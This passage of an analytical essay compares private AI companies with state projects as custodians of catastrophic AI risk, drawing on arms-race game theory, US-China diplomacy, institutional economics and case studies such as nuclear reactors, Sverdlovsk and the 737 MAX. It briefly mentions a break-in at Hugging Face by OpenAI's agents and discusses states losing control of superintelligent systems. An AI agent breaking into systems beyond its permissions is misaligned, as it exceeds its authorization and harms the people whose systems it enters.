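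A state seeking a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to remove that power's ability to retaliate. The rival would see a superintelligence project with this aim as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The leader could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no reason to race them. The project would probably be too big to keep secret. Rivals might hold off if they expected to win themselves, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

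Better security doesn't remove the problem. If rivals can steal the research, the leader gains little by being first, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a related model in which countries end up sabotaging each other, even though they would grow fastest by cooperating.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. A system that could defeat any army would also be a deadly threat to the state that owned it. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country such a sudden advantage, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

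Katzke and Futerman also explain why a state might build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own project. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers an equally bad outcome. A government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10 per cent risk and build. But an agreement that cut the 20 per cent risk to below 10 per cent would make holding back the better choice, even for a government that cared nothing about foreigners.

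In their illustration of this trust problem, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their explanation requires this order.) A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation.

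That figure assumes that officials give the dangers their full weight, which public choice theory gives reasons to doubt. Officials who valued mutual restraint at 3 instead of 10 would hold back only if they thought the other side more likely than not to do the same. Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only to a sudden, decisive breakthrough. If AI spreads gradually through economies and armies, coming second is less dangerous and rivals have less reason to attack.

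### What governments have done

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The United States has not followed this advice literally, but it has adopted much of the language. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The declaration imposed no binding limits, so declining it mainly signaled the two governments' priorities.

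In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, usually known as America's AI Action Plan. It aimed for global dominance in AI through lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI to allies. It also proposed testing frontier models for national security risks and enforcing chip controls more strictly.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which brings together the Department of Energy's supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools to speed up research. The executive order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the mission applies AI to science, with private companies as partners. So far the US government has joined the race between states and left its companies free to compete with each other.

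China has expressed more support for international rules. Three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027. Abraham and colleagues suggest that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, it would lose less by coming second and have less reason to speed up.

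China also restricts technology for strategic reasons. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Like American chip controls, these rules could slow other countries without slowing the country that imposes them.

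American leaders still decide how cautious to be at home with the race in mind. In September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In early November, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

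### What states can do that firms can't

A treaty that slowed both countries could meet Trump's condition. Companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law, and they have no right to inspect a foreign rival. States can exempt companies from that law, bind every company on their territory, admit each other's inspectors and punish violations. Katzke and Futerman expect any superintelligence project to need data centres large enough for other countries to detect. Whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices in chips could provide more evidence.

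States sign few arms control treaties. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, argue that inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without exposing military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that inspection is easiest when outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and the technology has not spread throughout the economy.

AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman argue that work on superintelligence would pass them, because it would look different from civilian AI and no economy would yet depend on it. But the companies most likely to build superintelligence also train models for ordinary customers, so inspectors might have to judge, before a model finished training, how capable it would become. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed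 much less computing power.

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, though the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

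In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This is an easy place to start, because both countries can make their systems safer without either falling behind. The incident channel could reduce the risk of war if it stopped one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But a few days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

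After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Compliance would be hard to verify, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice. None of the commitments the two governments announced limits how fast either country develops AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two governments also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said that new American restrictions on AI chips could strain relations again.

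## How should two flawed institutions be compared?

Competing companies have reasons to neglect a catastrophe, and governments have reasons to neglect it or race towards it. The faults of one are not enough to decide who should hold the risk, because the other may be worse. The American economist Harold Demsetz made this point in a 1969 article that criticised other economists for comparing real markets with an imaginary ideal. He called this the "nirvana approach", which gave the nirvana fallacy its name. His own method, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), was to compare arrangements that could actually exist. The ideal is still useful as a yardstick, since the best of these arrangements is the one closest to it.

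Demsetz's main target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that private firms would invest too little in invention. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body not run for profit, needed to pay for research. As the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) recounts, Demsetz accused Arrow of three fallacies:

- **The grass is always greener.** Arrow examined the market closely, found it wanting and recommended the government without examining it as closely.
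- **The free lunch.** Arrow called the market inefficient partly because it lacked contracts that would let inventors pass their risks to others. Demsetz replied that such contracts cost money to supply. Miners leave some iron ore in the ground because it costs too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.
- **People could be different.** Arrow counted it against the market that people avoid risk and take less care once they have insurance. But officials avoid risk too. Demsetz thought politicians held back improvements to the postal service because layoffs might cost them votes.

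These mistakes are easy to make about AI. Someone who argues that companies race, so the state should build frontier AI instead, has examined only the companies. Someone who calls a company negligent for not testing for every danger has overlooked that tests cost money and take time. In the trillion-dollar example, the $2 billion tests were well worth buying, but they would not have been if they had saved society only $1 billion. A plan that works only if ministers stop thinking about elections, or executives about profit, assumes that people will behave differently from how they do now.

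Ronald Coase had asked for the same kind of comparison in 1960. He argued that every way of dealing with a harmful side effect has costs, including private bargaining, a merger of the firms involved, a government rule and doing nothing. He described the government as a kind of super-firm, which can give orders instead of bargaining but doesn't face the competition that disciplines an ordinary firm. He thought only patient study of how each arrangement works in practice could show which was best.

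### Faults that spread

Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, developed a theory of government failure to match the theory of market failure. Wolf (1978), in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*, published in a journal the next year, treats market failure as a necessary but not a sufficient reason for a government to intervene. Policymakers should compare the faults a market has already shown with the faults its replacement is likely to have. Wolf lists four:

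- "Internalities" are an organisation's private goals, which can displace its public purpose. An AI agency might judge itself by how many inspections it completes, for instance, and choose easy ones.
- Redundant and rising costs are common because taxes pay for the work whether or not it succeeds.
- Derived externalities are side effects of the remedy, as when one country merges its AI projects and a rival merges its own in response.
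- Distributional inequity can involve power as well as money. A state AI project might give a few officials far too much of it.

Berg (1985), in *Public Deficiencies*, objected that a market rests on one basic way of making decisions, while a government combines several, so the two can't be compared directly. This is a good reason to compare specific arrangements instead. An inspectorate whose orders companies can challenge in court is quite different from a secret military laboratory, though both belong to the state.

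Neil Komesar, a law professor, pointed out in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that the conditions that make one institution work badly often affect its alternatives too. If a factory's smoke does a little harm to each of a million people, the market fails because they won't bargain with the factory, but they probably won't sue or lobby either. Frontier AI has this problem in an extreme form. Everyone is a possible victim, and the danger is hard to understand, so customers, judges and voters may all misjudge it. The case for replacing the market is therefore strongest where courts and government are also likely to work badly.

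### The fallacy in the AI debate

One reader objected to Tabarrok that companies care only about next quarter's profit. The objection treated a fault of companies as a point in favour of governments, but governments have short horizons too. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They write that regulation can align private incentives with public goals, "provided design and enforcement remain proportionate". They also explain how this condition, which supporters of regulation can easily take for granted, may fail. For example, rules can protect large firms from competitors or write early guesses about a technology into law.

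Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, partly makes the opposite mistake. Stout criticises a plan for licensed private bodies to verify that AI systems are safe, because companies would pay their own verifiers, an arrangement that worked badly with credit-rating agencies, and because legal categories fail to keep up with what AI can do. Stout suggests that clear rules against specific misuse, along with widespread defensive AI, may work better. But clear rules need up-to-date legal categories too, and spreading capable AI could help attackers as well as defenders. Rules against misuse also do little about a company that loses control of its own model.

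Tomei and colleagues recommend insurance as a way to make AI companies more careful, but they point out that insurers can't easily see inside AI systems and that a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses across many industries at once.

### Disorder and dictatorship

Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003), in *The New Comparative Economics*, compare institutions on a graph. One axis measures disorder, the losses that private parties inflict on others through theft, fraud, accidents or monopoly. The other measures dictatorship, the losses that the state inflicts or helps favoured firms to inflict. A curve called the institutional possibility frontier shows the least disorder a society can achieve at each level of dictatorship. The best point on the curve is the one with the smallest total loss.

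Djankov and colleagues place four ways of controlling business along this curve, in order of increasing state power. A society should move to the next one only if the move reduces disorder by more than it increases dictatorship. The invented figures below, in arbitrary units of loss, show how the answer can differ between two AI problems.

| | Chatbot errors: disorder + dictatorship | Catastrophe: disorder + dictatorship |
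|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | 10 + 0 = 10 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Private lawsuits | 4 + 1 = 5 | 90 + 1 = 91 |
| Regulation | 3 + 4 = 7 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| State ownership | 2 + 10 = 12 | 20 + 40 = 60 |

Lawsuits work best for chatbot errors, because victims can identify the company and it can afford to pay them. They do little to prevent a catastrophe, because the company could not pay the damages, so regulation has the lowest total loss there. The answer also depends on the country. Djankov and colleagues expect extra state power to do less harm where government is effective and open and the press is free. If the loss from dictatorship under state ownership were 15 instead of 40, state ownership's total would be 35, which is lower than regulation's.

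Djankov and colleagues use the graph to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917. Railways and other large firms could hire better lawyers than the people they injured, and they sometimes bribed judges. As Komesar's argument would suggest, big business also gained influence over the new regulators. Djankov and colleagues still think regulation was an improvement, because regulators can be experts, can act before harm occurs, and may be harder to sway than a judge with no stake in the policy. They think the case for regulation is strongest when one side is much more powerful than the other, and a trillion-dollar AI company is much more powerful than most of the people it could harm.

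Another option, between lawsuits and regulation, is for the government to write a specific rule and let private parties enforce it in court. It is easier to prove that a company skipped a required test than that it was careless. With AI, such a suit could succeed before any catastrophe, when the company could still afford the penalty. But the law would have to let people sue before they were harmed.

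The graph is less useful if giving the state more power also increases disorder. Djankov and colleagues accept that this can happen. Price controls, for example, let officials do favours, but they also cause queues and bribery. A national AI project might have a similar effect if it set off a race with another country. If it increased both accidents and abuse, it would be worse than the arrangement it replaced, whatever weight people gave to each risk.

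### What a contract can't specify

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private firm. No contract can cover every situation, and whoever owns the operation decides what to do in the situations the contract leaves out. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another incomplete contract, so their reasoning also applies to AI companies that a government regulates but doesn't pay.

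In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), while the improvements are worth β(i). Each unit of effort costs 1. Society does best when one more unit of either kind of effort would bring a gain of exactly 1:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

The dash marks the effect of a little more effort. A private owner keeps all the savings and ignores the damage to quality. To get paid for an improvement, the owner must bargain with the government, and ends up with half its value:

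c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

A public manager needs the government's consent for both kinds of change and so takes the damage into account, but receives only a fraction of any gain:

(λ/2)·[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)·β′(i) = 1

Here λ is 1 if the government can't replace the manager, and lower if it can. The private owner therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the public manager does too little of both.

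Suppose that c(e) is 20√e and β(i) is 20√i, in millions of dollars, and that λ is 0.5. The net gains to society are:

| Quality lost for each dollar saved | Private owner | Public manager | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | $115 million | $65 million | $149 million |
| 90 cents | −$5 million | $44 million | $101 million |

The public manager does better once the damage exceeds about 63 cents for each dollar saved. Hart and colleagues assume that this damage never exceeds a dollar, but with frontier AI it could be far greater. Skipping the tests in the trillion-dollar example would cause $25 of expected harm for each dollar saved.

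Hart and colleagues favour private firms for collecting rubbish, because cutting corners there does little harm, and for making weapons, because governments can specify how they should perform and innovation is very valuable. They would keep foreign policy in government hands, since nobody can list in advance the situations diplomats will face. They also make a case for public prisons, because contracts with private prisons say little about the quality of guards. In one 15-month period, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. Differences in reporting may explain some of the gap.

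A contract or regulation can specify only some of the work of AI safety. A regulation can require a company to run a named test or protect its model's weights to a certain level, but it can't list every danger a new model might have or specify how hard the staff should look for dangers nobody has thought of. A company could meet every written requirement and still save money by searching less. Hart and colleagues expect competition to protect quality when buyers can judge it, but AI customers can't judge a small change in the chance of catastrophe.

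The model assumes that officials can see the damage from cost cutting, even if they couldn't prove it in court. If only the developers know which precautions matter, officials may approve harmful cuts even in a state project. The model also assumes an honest government. When Hart and colleagues drop that assumption, the result depends on the kind of dishonesty. Politicians who take bribes privatise too much, because people will pay larger bribes for a private business than for a public job that the government can take back. Politicians who reward their supporters with public jobs privatise too little.

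A state AI project might at least innovate more than most public services, because its best researchers would be hard to replace. If λ were 1, the public manager's figure in the table's last row would rise from $44 million to $76 million.

### Four labs or one state project

Suppose that each of four companies has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

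1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

Now suppose the government replaces the companies with one state project, which has a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident and a 1 per cent chance that someone uses the project to seize or abuse power on a similar scale. The combined chance is

1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 3.0%

On these numbers, the state project is safer, even though its accident risk is twice that of any one company. But if its risk of abuse is 2 per cent, its total risk rises to 3.96 per cent, just above the companies' combined 3.94 per cent. The table also shows an arrangement in which an inspectorate halves each company's risk but adds a 0.5 per cent risk of abuse.

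| Arrangement | Accident risk | Abuse risk | Total in one year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies | 1% each | Not counted | 3.9% | 33% |
| State project, low abuse risk | 2% | 1% | 3.0% | 26% |
| State project, higher abuse risk | 2% | 2% | 4.0% | 33% |
| Four inspected companies | 0.5% each | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% |

The inspected companies look best only because the example assumes that inspection works. Preferring them on that basis alone would be another case of the nirvana fallacy.

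The ranking also depends on several other assumptions. If the companies use similar methods, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where one company's failure means that all four fail, their combined risk is only 1 per cent, which makes them safer than the state project. The example also ignores foreign countries. If the state project caused a rival state to take an extra 1 per cent risk, the total risk would rise from 3.0 to 3.95 per cent, and the project would lose its advantage.

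Finally, the example treats abuse of power as being as bad as a catastrophic accident. Someone who thought abuse was half as bad would still prefer the state project to the four uninspected companies if the risk of abuse was 2 per cent. Carvão and colleagues argue that no method of comparing policies can avoid such value judgements, so analysts should state theirs.

### Seven predictions to test

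Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, but the theories also predict how companies and governments will behave. The table lists seven predictions about AI and the evidence that would count against each.

| | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firms relax costly promises that rivals do not match. | Firms repeatedly delay or withhold valuable models to keep a promise, although rivals go ahead. |
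| 2 | Firms guard customers better than strangers. | Without legal pressure, firms spend as much and act as fast to prevent harm to outsiders as to paying users. |
| 3 | Firms disclose bad news late. | Firms promptly report serious incidents that outsiders would not otherwise have discovered. |
| 4 | Governments act after visible harm, not before. | Governments pass and enforce binding rules against a danger that has not yet caused visible harm. |
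| 5 | Governments put national advantage above global safety. | A government with a lead accepts limits that cost it part of that lead in order to reduce risk for everyone. |
| 6 | Governments use powers over AI for political ends. | Officials apply the same rules to allies and critics, and keep to the safety purposes for which they received the powers. |
| 7 | Governments write rules that follow organised interests. | Rules protect the general public at the expense of well-organised groups that fought them. |

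One example isn't enough to settle any of these predictions. A promise that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence about the first, and a government gives up no advantage by signing a declaration that sets no limits. The seventh is especially easy to confirm after the fact, because some organised group will usually like any rule. A fairer test would be to identify what the best-organised groups wanted beforehand and check whether they got it.

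The first and fifth predictions both describe a competitor that refuses to fall behind. If both turn out to be right, they give no reason to prefer either custodian. Even a clear result may be hard to use because, as Wolf observed, the theory of market failure can usually predict the direction of an effect but rarely its size. The record might show that companies neglect strangers and that governments misuse their powers, without showing which does more harm.

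### Objections to the method

The calculation helps show which guess matters, even though nobody knows the probabilities. In the four-company example, raising the estimated risk of a future abuse of power from 1 to 2 per cent reversed the ranking, and no expert can measure that risk so precisely. But if the other figures are right, the choice between four companies and a state project depends on whether the risk is above or below 1.98 per cent, so someone who thinks it is probably 10 per cent doesn't need a precise estimate.

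Comparing real institutions can also favour whatever exists, because only existing arrangements have a record. Demsetz's free-lunch argument can encourage this bias. The Fraser Institute, for example, calls the absence of many of the contracts Arrow wanted a market success, arguing that markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. But companies and their customers have little reason to count costs that fall on strangers, so a safety measure may be missing even if it is worth its cost. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Coase calls the choice between institutions a "factual question" but sees a "prima facie case against intervention", partly because studies had found that American regulation commonly made matters worse. Pigou had seen a prima facie case for intervention.

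With AI, a record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the existing arrangement is safe. If four companies carried a combined 3.9 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, they would have an 89 per cent chance of getting through three years without one. Studying smaller failures can help, provided they have the same causes as large ones.

A comparison of yearly risks also leaves out whether a country could reverse its choice. Suppose the companies' combined risk is 4 per cent a year, and a state project's is equally likely to be 2 or 6 per cent. The project's risk also averages 4 per cent, so the two look equal. But suppose the country could learn the project's true risk within a year, perhaps by watching how officials used smaller powers over AI. It could then start the project if the risk was 2 per cent and leave AI with the companies if it was 6. Its yearly risk from then on would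 average 3 per cent. If it started the project now and could never close it, the average would stay at 4 per cent.

Waiting can also remove options. Carvão and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do, and changing course is expensive by the time its effects are clear. Hart and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a government sells its nuclear weapons to a private company. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for the company to clearly break its contract, and by then it might be too late to take the weapons back.

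## What does the record of other dangerous industries show?

Companies and governments have both run dangerous facilities for decades, and some are similar enough to compare. A city-owned power station and a private one burn the same fuels and must follow the same law. If public owners care more about strangers than private owners do, the public station should break that law less often.

### Public and private polluters

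Konisky and Teodoro (2016) found the opposite in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, a study of two American laws. The Clean Air Act mainly protects a facility's neighbours, while the Safe Drinking Water Act protects customers who can't tell whether their water is safe. The air data, from 2000 to 2011, cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. The water data, from 2010 to 2013, cover 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, and governments owned 89 per cent of them.

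Public facilities might break more rules simply because they are larger or serve poorer areas. Konisky and Teodoro therefore used regression analysis to estimate the effect of ownership after accounting for size, past breaches and penalties, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

| Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Difference | Statistically significant? |
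|---|---|---|
| Breaking any air rule | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air breaches | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaches of water health rules | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for an air breach | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for an air breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a water breach | 3% less likely | No |

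The first four figures express the gap as a share of the average for all facilities. About 11 per cent of plants and hospitals broke an air rule in a typical year, so 9 per cent more is only about one percentage point. For water, the gap is wider when the baseline is a similar private utility instead of the average one, with the regression coefficients implying 62 per cent more health breaches and 73 per cent more failures to test or report. The failures to test or report are better evidence about management, because health breaches also depend on how clean the river or well was.

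When Konisky and Teodoro included every other kind of large air polluter, the gap in air breaches was no longer statistically significant. Public utilities may also have harder jobs, since they sometimes serve places that no company wants to serve. Most of the public owners were local governments, which ran 302 of the 346 public power plants, and a city utility is very different from a national AI project.

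### Why governments find it hard to punish each other

An owner who cares only about money obeys a rule if that costs less than breaking it. Suppose a filter costs $1.1 million and the fine for not fitting one is $5 million. A private owner with a 25 per cent chance of being fined faces an expected fine of $1.25 million, so it fits the filter. If a public owner's chance is a fifth lower, at 20 per cent, its expected fine is $1 million, so breaking the rule is cheaper.

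Obeying the rule is also harder for a public manager. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a filter on to its customers, but a city manager has to persuade politicians to raise bills or taxes.

Regulators have their own reasons to enforce rules less strictly against public agencies. A fine on a city utility takes money from the same public that the rule protects. A regulator can threaten to close a company, because a competitor can replace it, but can't close a city's only water supply or, in Konisky and Teodoro's example, put the US Navy out of business. Public agencies also have powerful allies. After the courts blocked the Tellico Dam under endangered species law, Congress granted an exemption to its builder, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company.

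The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded in 1977 that people who want more regulation may need to leave day-to-day management in private hands. This is an argument against letting the state both build and inspect frontier AI. It holds even if the officials running a state project were more public-spirited than company executives.

### Nuclear reactors under new owners

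A stronger profit motive might make private owners more careful, since they obey rules partly because disobeying costs them money, or it might tempt them to cut corners. American nuclear power offers a test. From the late 1990s, utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Most of the utilities were private too, but state commissions had set their prices to let them recover their costs and earn a fair return. The transfers therefore strengthened the profit motive without privatizing the reactors.

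Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, examined whether the new owners were less safe. Reactors everywhere were becoming safer, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have flattered them. Hausman instead compared the change at the transferred reactors with the change at the others over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. An earlier version of the study, in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), gives these estimates for 103 reactors:

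| | Change under new owners | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

The second column matters because the transferred reactors produced about 10 per cent more electricity, which gave them more opportunities to go wrong. Its figures for shutdowns and enforcement actions are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but no figure in the first column is. Precise estimates are difficult because the events are rare. The average reactor, for example, had a fire about once in 14 years.

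Profit and safety could go together because a reactor costs a great deal to build but little to run. Hausman cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil fuel plants, which usually set the market price. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, so at a margin of 1.88 cents its owner loses about $450,000 each day it is idle. A price-regulated utility could often charge its customers for replacement power, but the new owners bore the loss themselves. One of them, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment from one reactor to another on the company jet to fix a generator.

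This incentive applies only to safety problems that stop the reactor. A failed pump may stop it directly, but lax security does so only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds out and acts. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) stresses that the explanation depends heavily on the commission's power to close unsafe plants, and that the result might not hold under weaker regulation. Profit alone gives owners too little reason to prevent a meltdown, because the law caps their liability. An owner about to close a plant for good might also skip repairs, since it would have no future earnings to protect.

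In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as problems in the data and method, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a *Comment* (2019) in the same journal. The evidence that the new owners made reactors safer is therefore shaky, but neither side found that the new owners made them more dangerous.

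Some evidence also suggests that the regulator's scrutiny matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors which waited longer for an operating licence later had fewer safety events, even after many statistical controls. Those reactors may have been safer for some other reason, but we would expect this pattern if long reviews uncovered problems.

### Pollution at American nuclear weapons plants

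The US government's nuclear weapons plants had no outside regulator for most of their history. By 1991 they covered 3,350 square miles and employed more than 100,000 people. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a report for Congress, found radioactive and other hazardous contamination at every major site. The data could neither prove nor rule out harm to the health of people nearby. Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported in *Nuclear Weapons Complex* that the clean-up might cost up to $1 trillion.

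The Office of Technology Assessment traced the contamination to several causes. Making weapons inevitably created waste, and officials knew little about what the waste would do and cared little about it. They put the urgent production of warheads ahead of health and the environment. The Department of Energy and its predecessor also regulated themselves for decades without independent oversight. In 1989 the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, blamed a "40-year culture cloaked in secrecy". According to High Country News' *Workers need protection*, the department was the only federal agency exempt from regulation by the national workplace safety agency.

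Government failure explains most of this. Wolf's concept of "internalities" fits well, because the department judged itself by its output of warheads, which reached tens of thousands. Rivalry with the Soviet Union made that goal seem paramount. But Pigou's reasoning about smoke also applies, since neighbours and later taxpayers bore the burden of the pollution instead of the officials who neglected it.

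Private industry left similar toxic waste behind, so the case doesn't show that companies would have been cleaner. But the weapons plants escaped outside regulation for longer. The Department of Energy didn't accept that environmental regulators had authority over its hazardous waste until the late 1980s, and then only gradually. In 1989 FBI agents searched the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado for evidence of violations, and plutonium work there stopped later that year. The government did eventually police its own plants, but only decades after the damage began.

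### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from a military microbiology facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Spores escaping from the facility would explain this pattern, which contaminated meat would not produce.

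The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its programme, Infection Control Today reports. Admitting the leak could have exposed the programme, and the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless patients quickly get the right antibiotics. The health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

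Market failure can't explain the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, because no company was involved. Military rivalry helps explain why the facility existed, and secrecy probably made the accident deadlier. The pattern of deaths shows where the anthrax came from but not why it escaped, so the case is better evidence about concealment than about carelessness. Companies hide accidents too, but few could get the secret police to help them withhold information from a city's doctors. Soviet and then Russian officials denied the leak for about ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

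### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists production pressure, faulty assumptions about the design and a culture of concealment among the causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

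The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017 after delegating many of its checks to Boeing employees, who acted for the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. Ball's point that capture needn't involve corruption applies here.

The usual account of an externality doesn't fit Boeing well because, unlike the firm in the trillion-dollar example, Boeing could expect to bear a large share of the harm and still failed to prevent it. At the $10 million a life that US agencies use, 346 deaths are a loss of about $3.5 billion. Boeing itself lost billions of dollars, as Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*. Its managers were racing to match a new Airbus model, and every delay had an immediate cost, while the software flaw cost them nothing until the first crash. A reactor owner, by contrast,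 starts losing money on the day a fault stops the plant.

Market failure and government failure both contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing hurried because of competition, and the regulator missed its mistakes because it had delegated certification work to the company. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide only after the second crash, which brought the death toll to 346.

### How far the record applies to AI

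The weapons plants, Sverdlovsk and the 737 MAX are well known because they went wrong, so they show how custodians fail but not how often. The two statistical studies avoid this problem, but they needed a lot of data. Between 1996 and 2009 alone, the reactors in Hausman's study had more than 1,200 unplanned shutdowns and power changes, and researchers still disagree about the result. There would be no comparable data on AI catastrophes. A company would have to operate for about 300 years without a catastrophe to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its yearly risk was below 1 per cent.

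Engineers largely know how small failures at a nuclear reactor lead to large ones. A loss of cooling water can end in a meltdown, for example, so unplanned shutdowns are a useful warning. Nobody has a comparable account of how small AI failures lead to large ones. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was clearly a bad sign, but nobody can calculate how much it should raise estimates of catastrophic risk.

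Regulators could also measure most of the older hazards. Air pollution rules set limits in tonnes of pollutant, nuclear plants record their workers' radiation doses, and an owner can't hide an unplanned reactor shutdown because the electricity grid meters the plant's output. AI inspectors have no comparable measurements and have to rely heavily on what the developer knows, as regulators relied on Boeing for the 737 MAX.

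Most of these hazards were local as well. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk harmed people and animals downwind, whereas people can copy a dangerous model and use it anywhere. The 737 MAX is again the closer comparison, because every aircraft had the same flaw, but regulators could ground them all. A company can likewise withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

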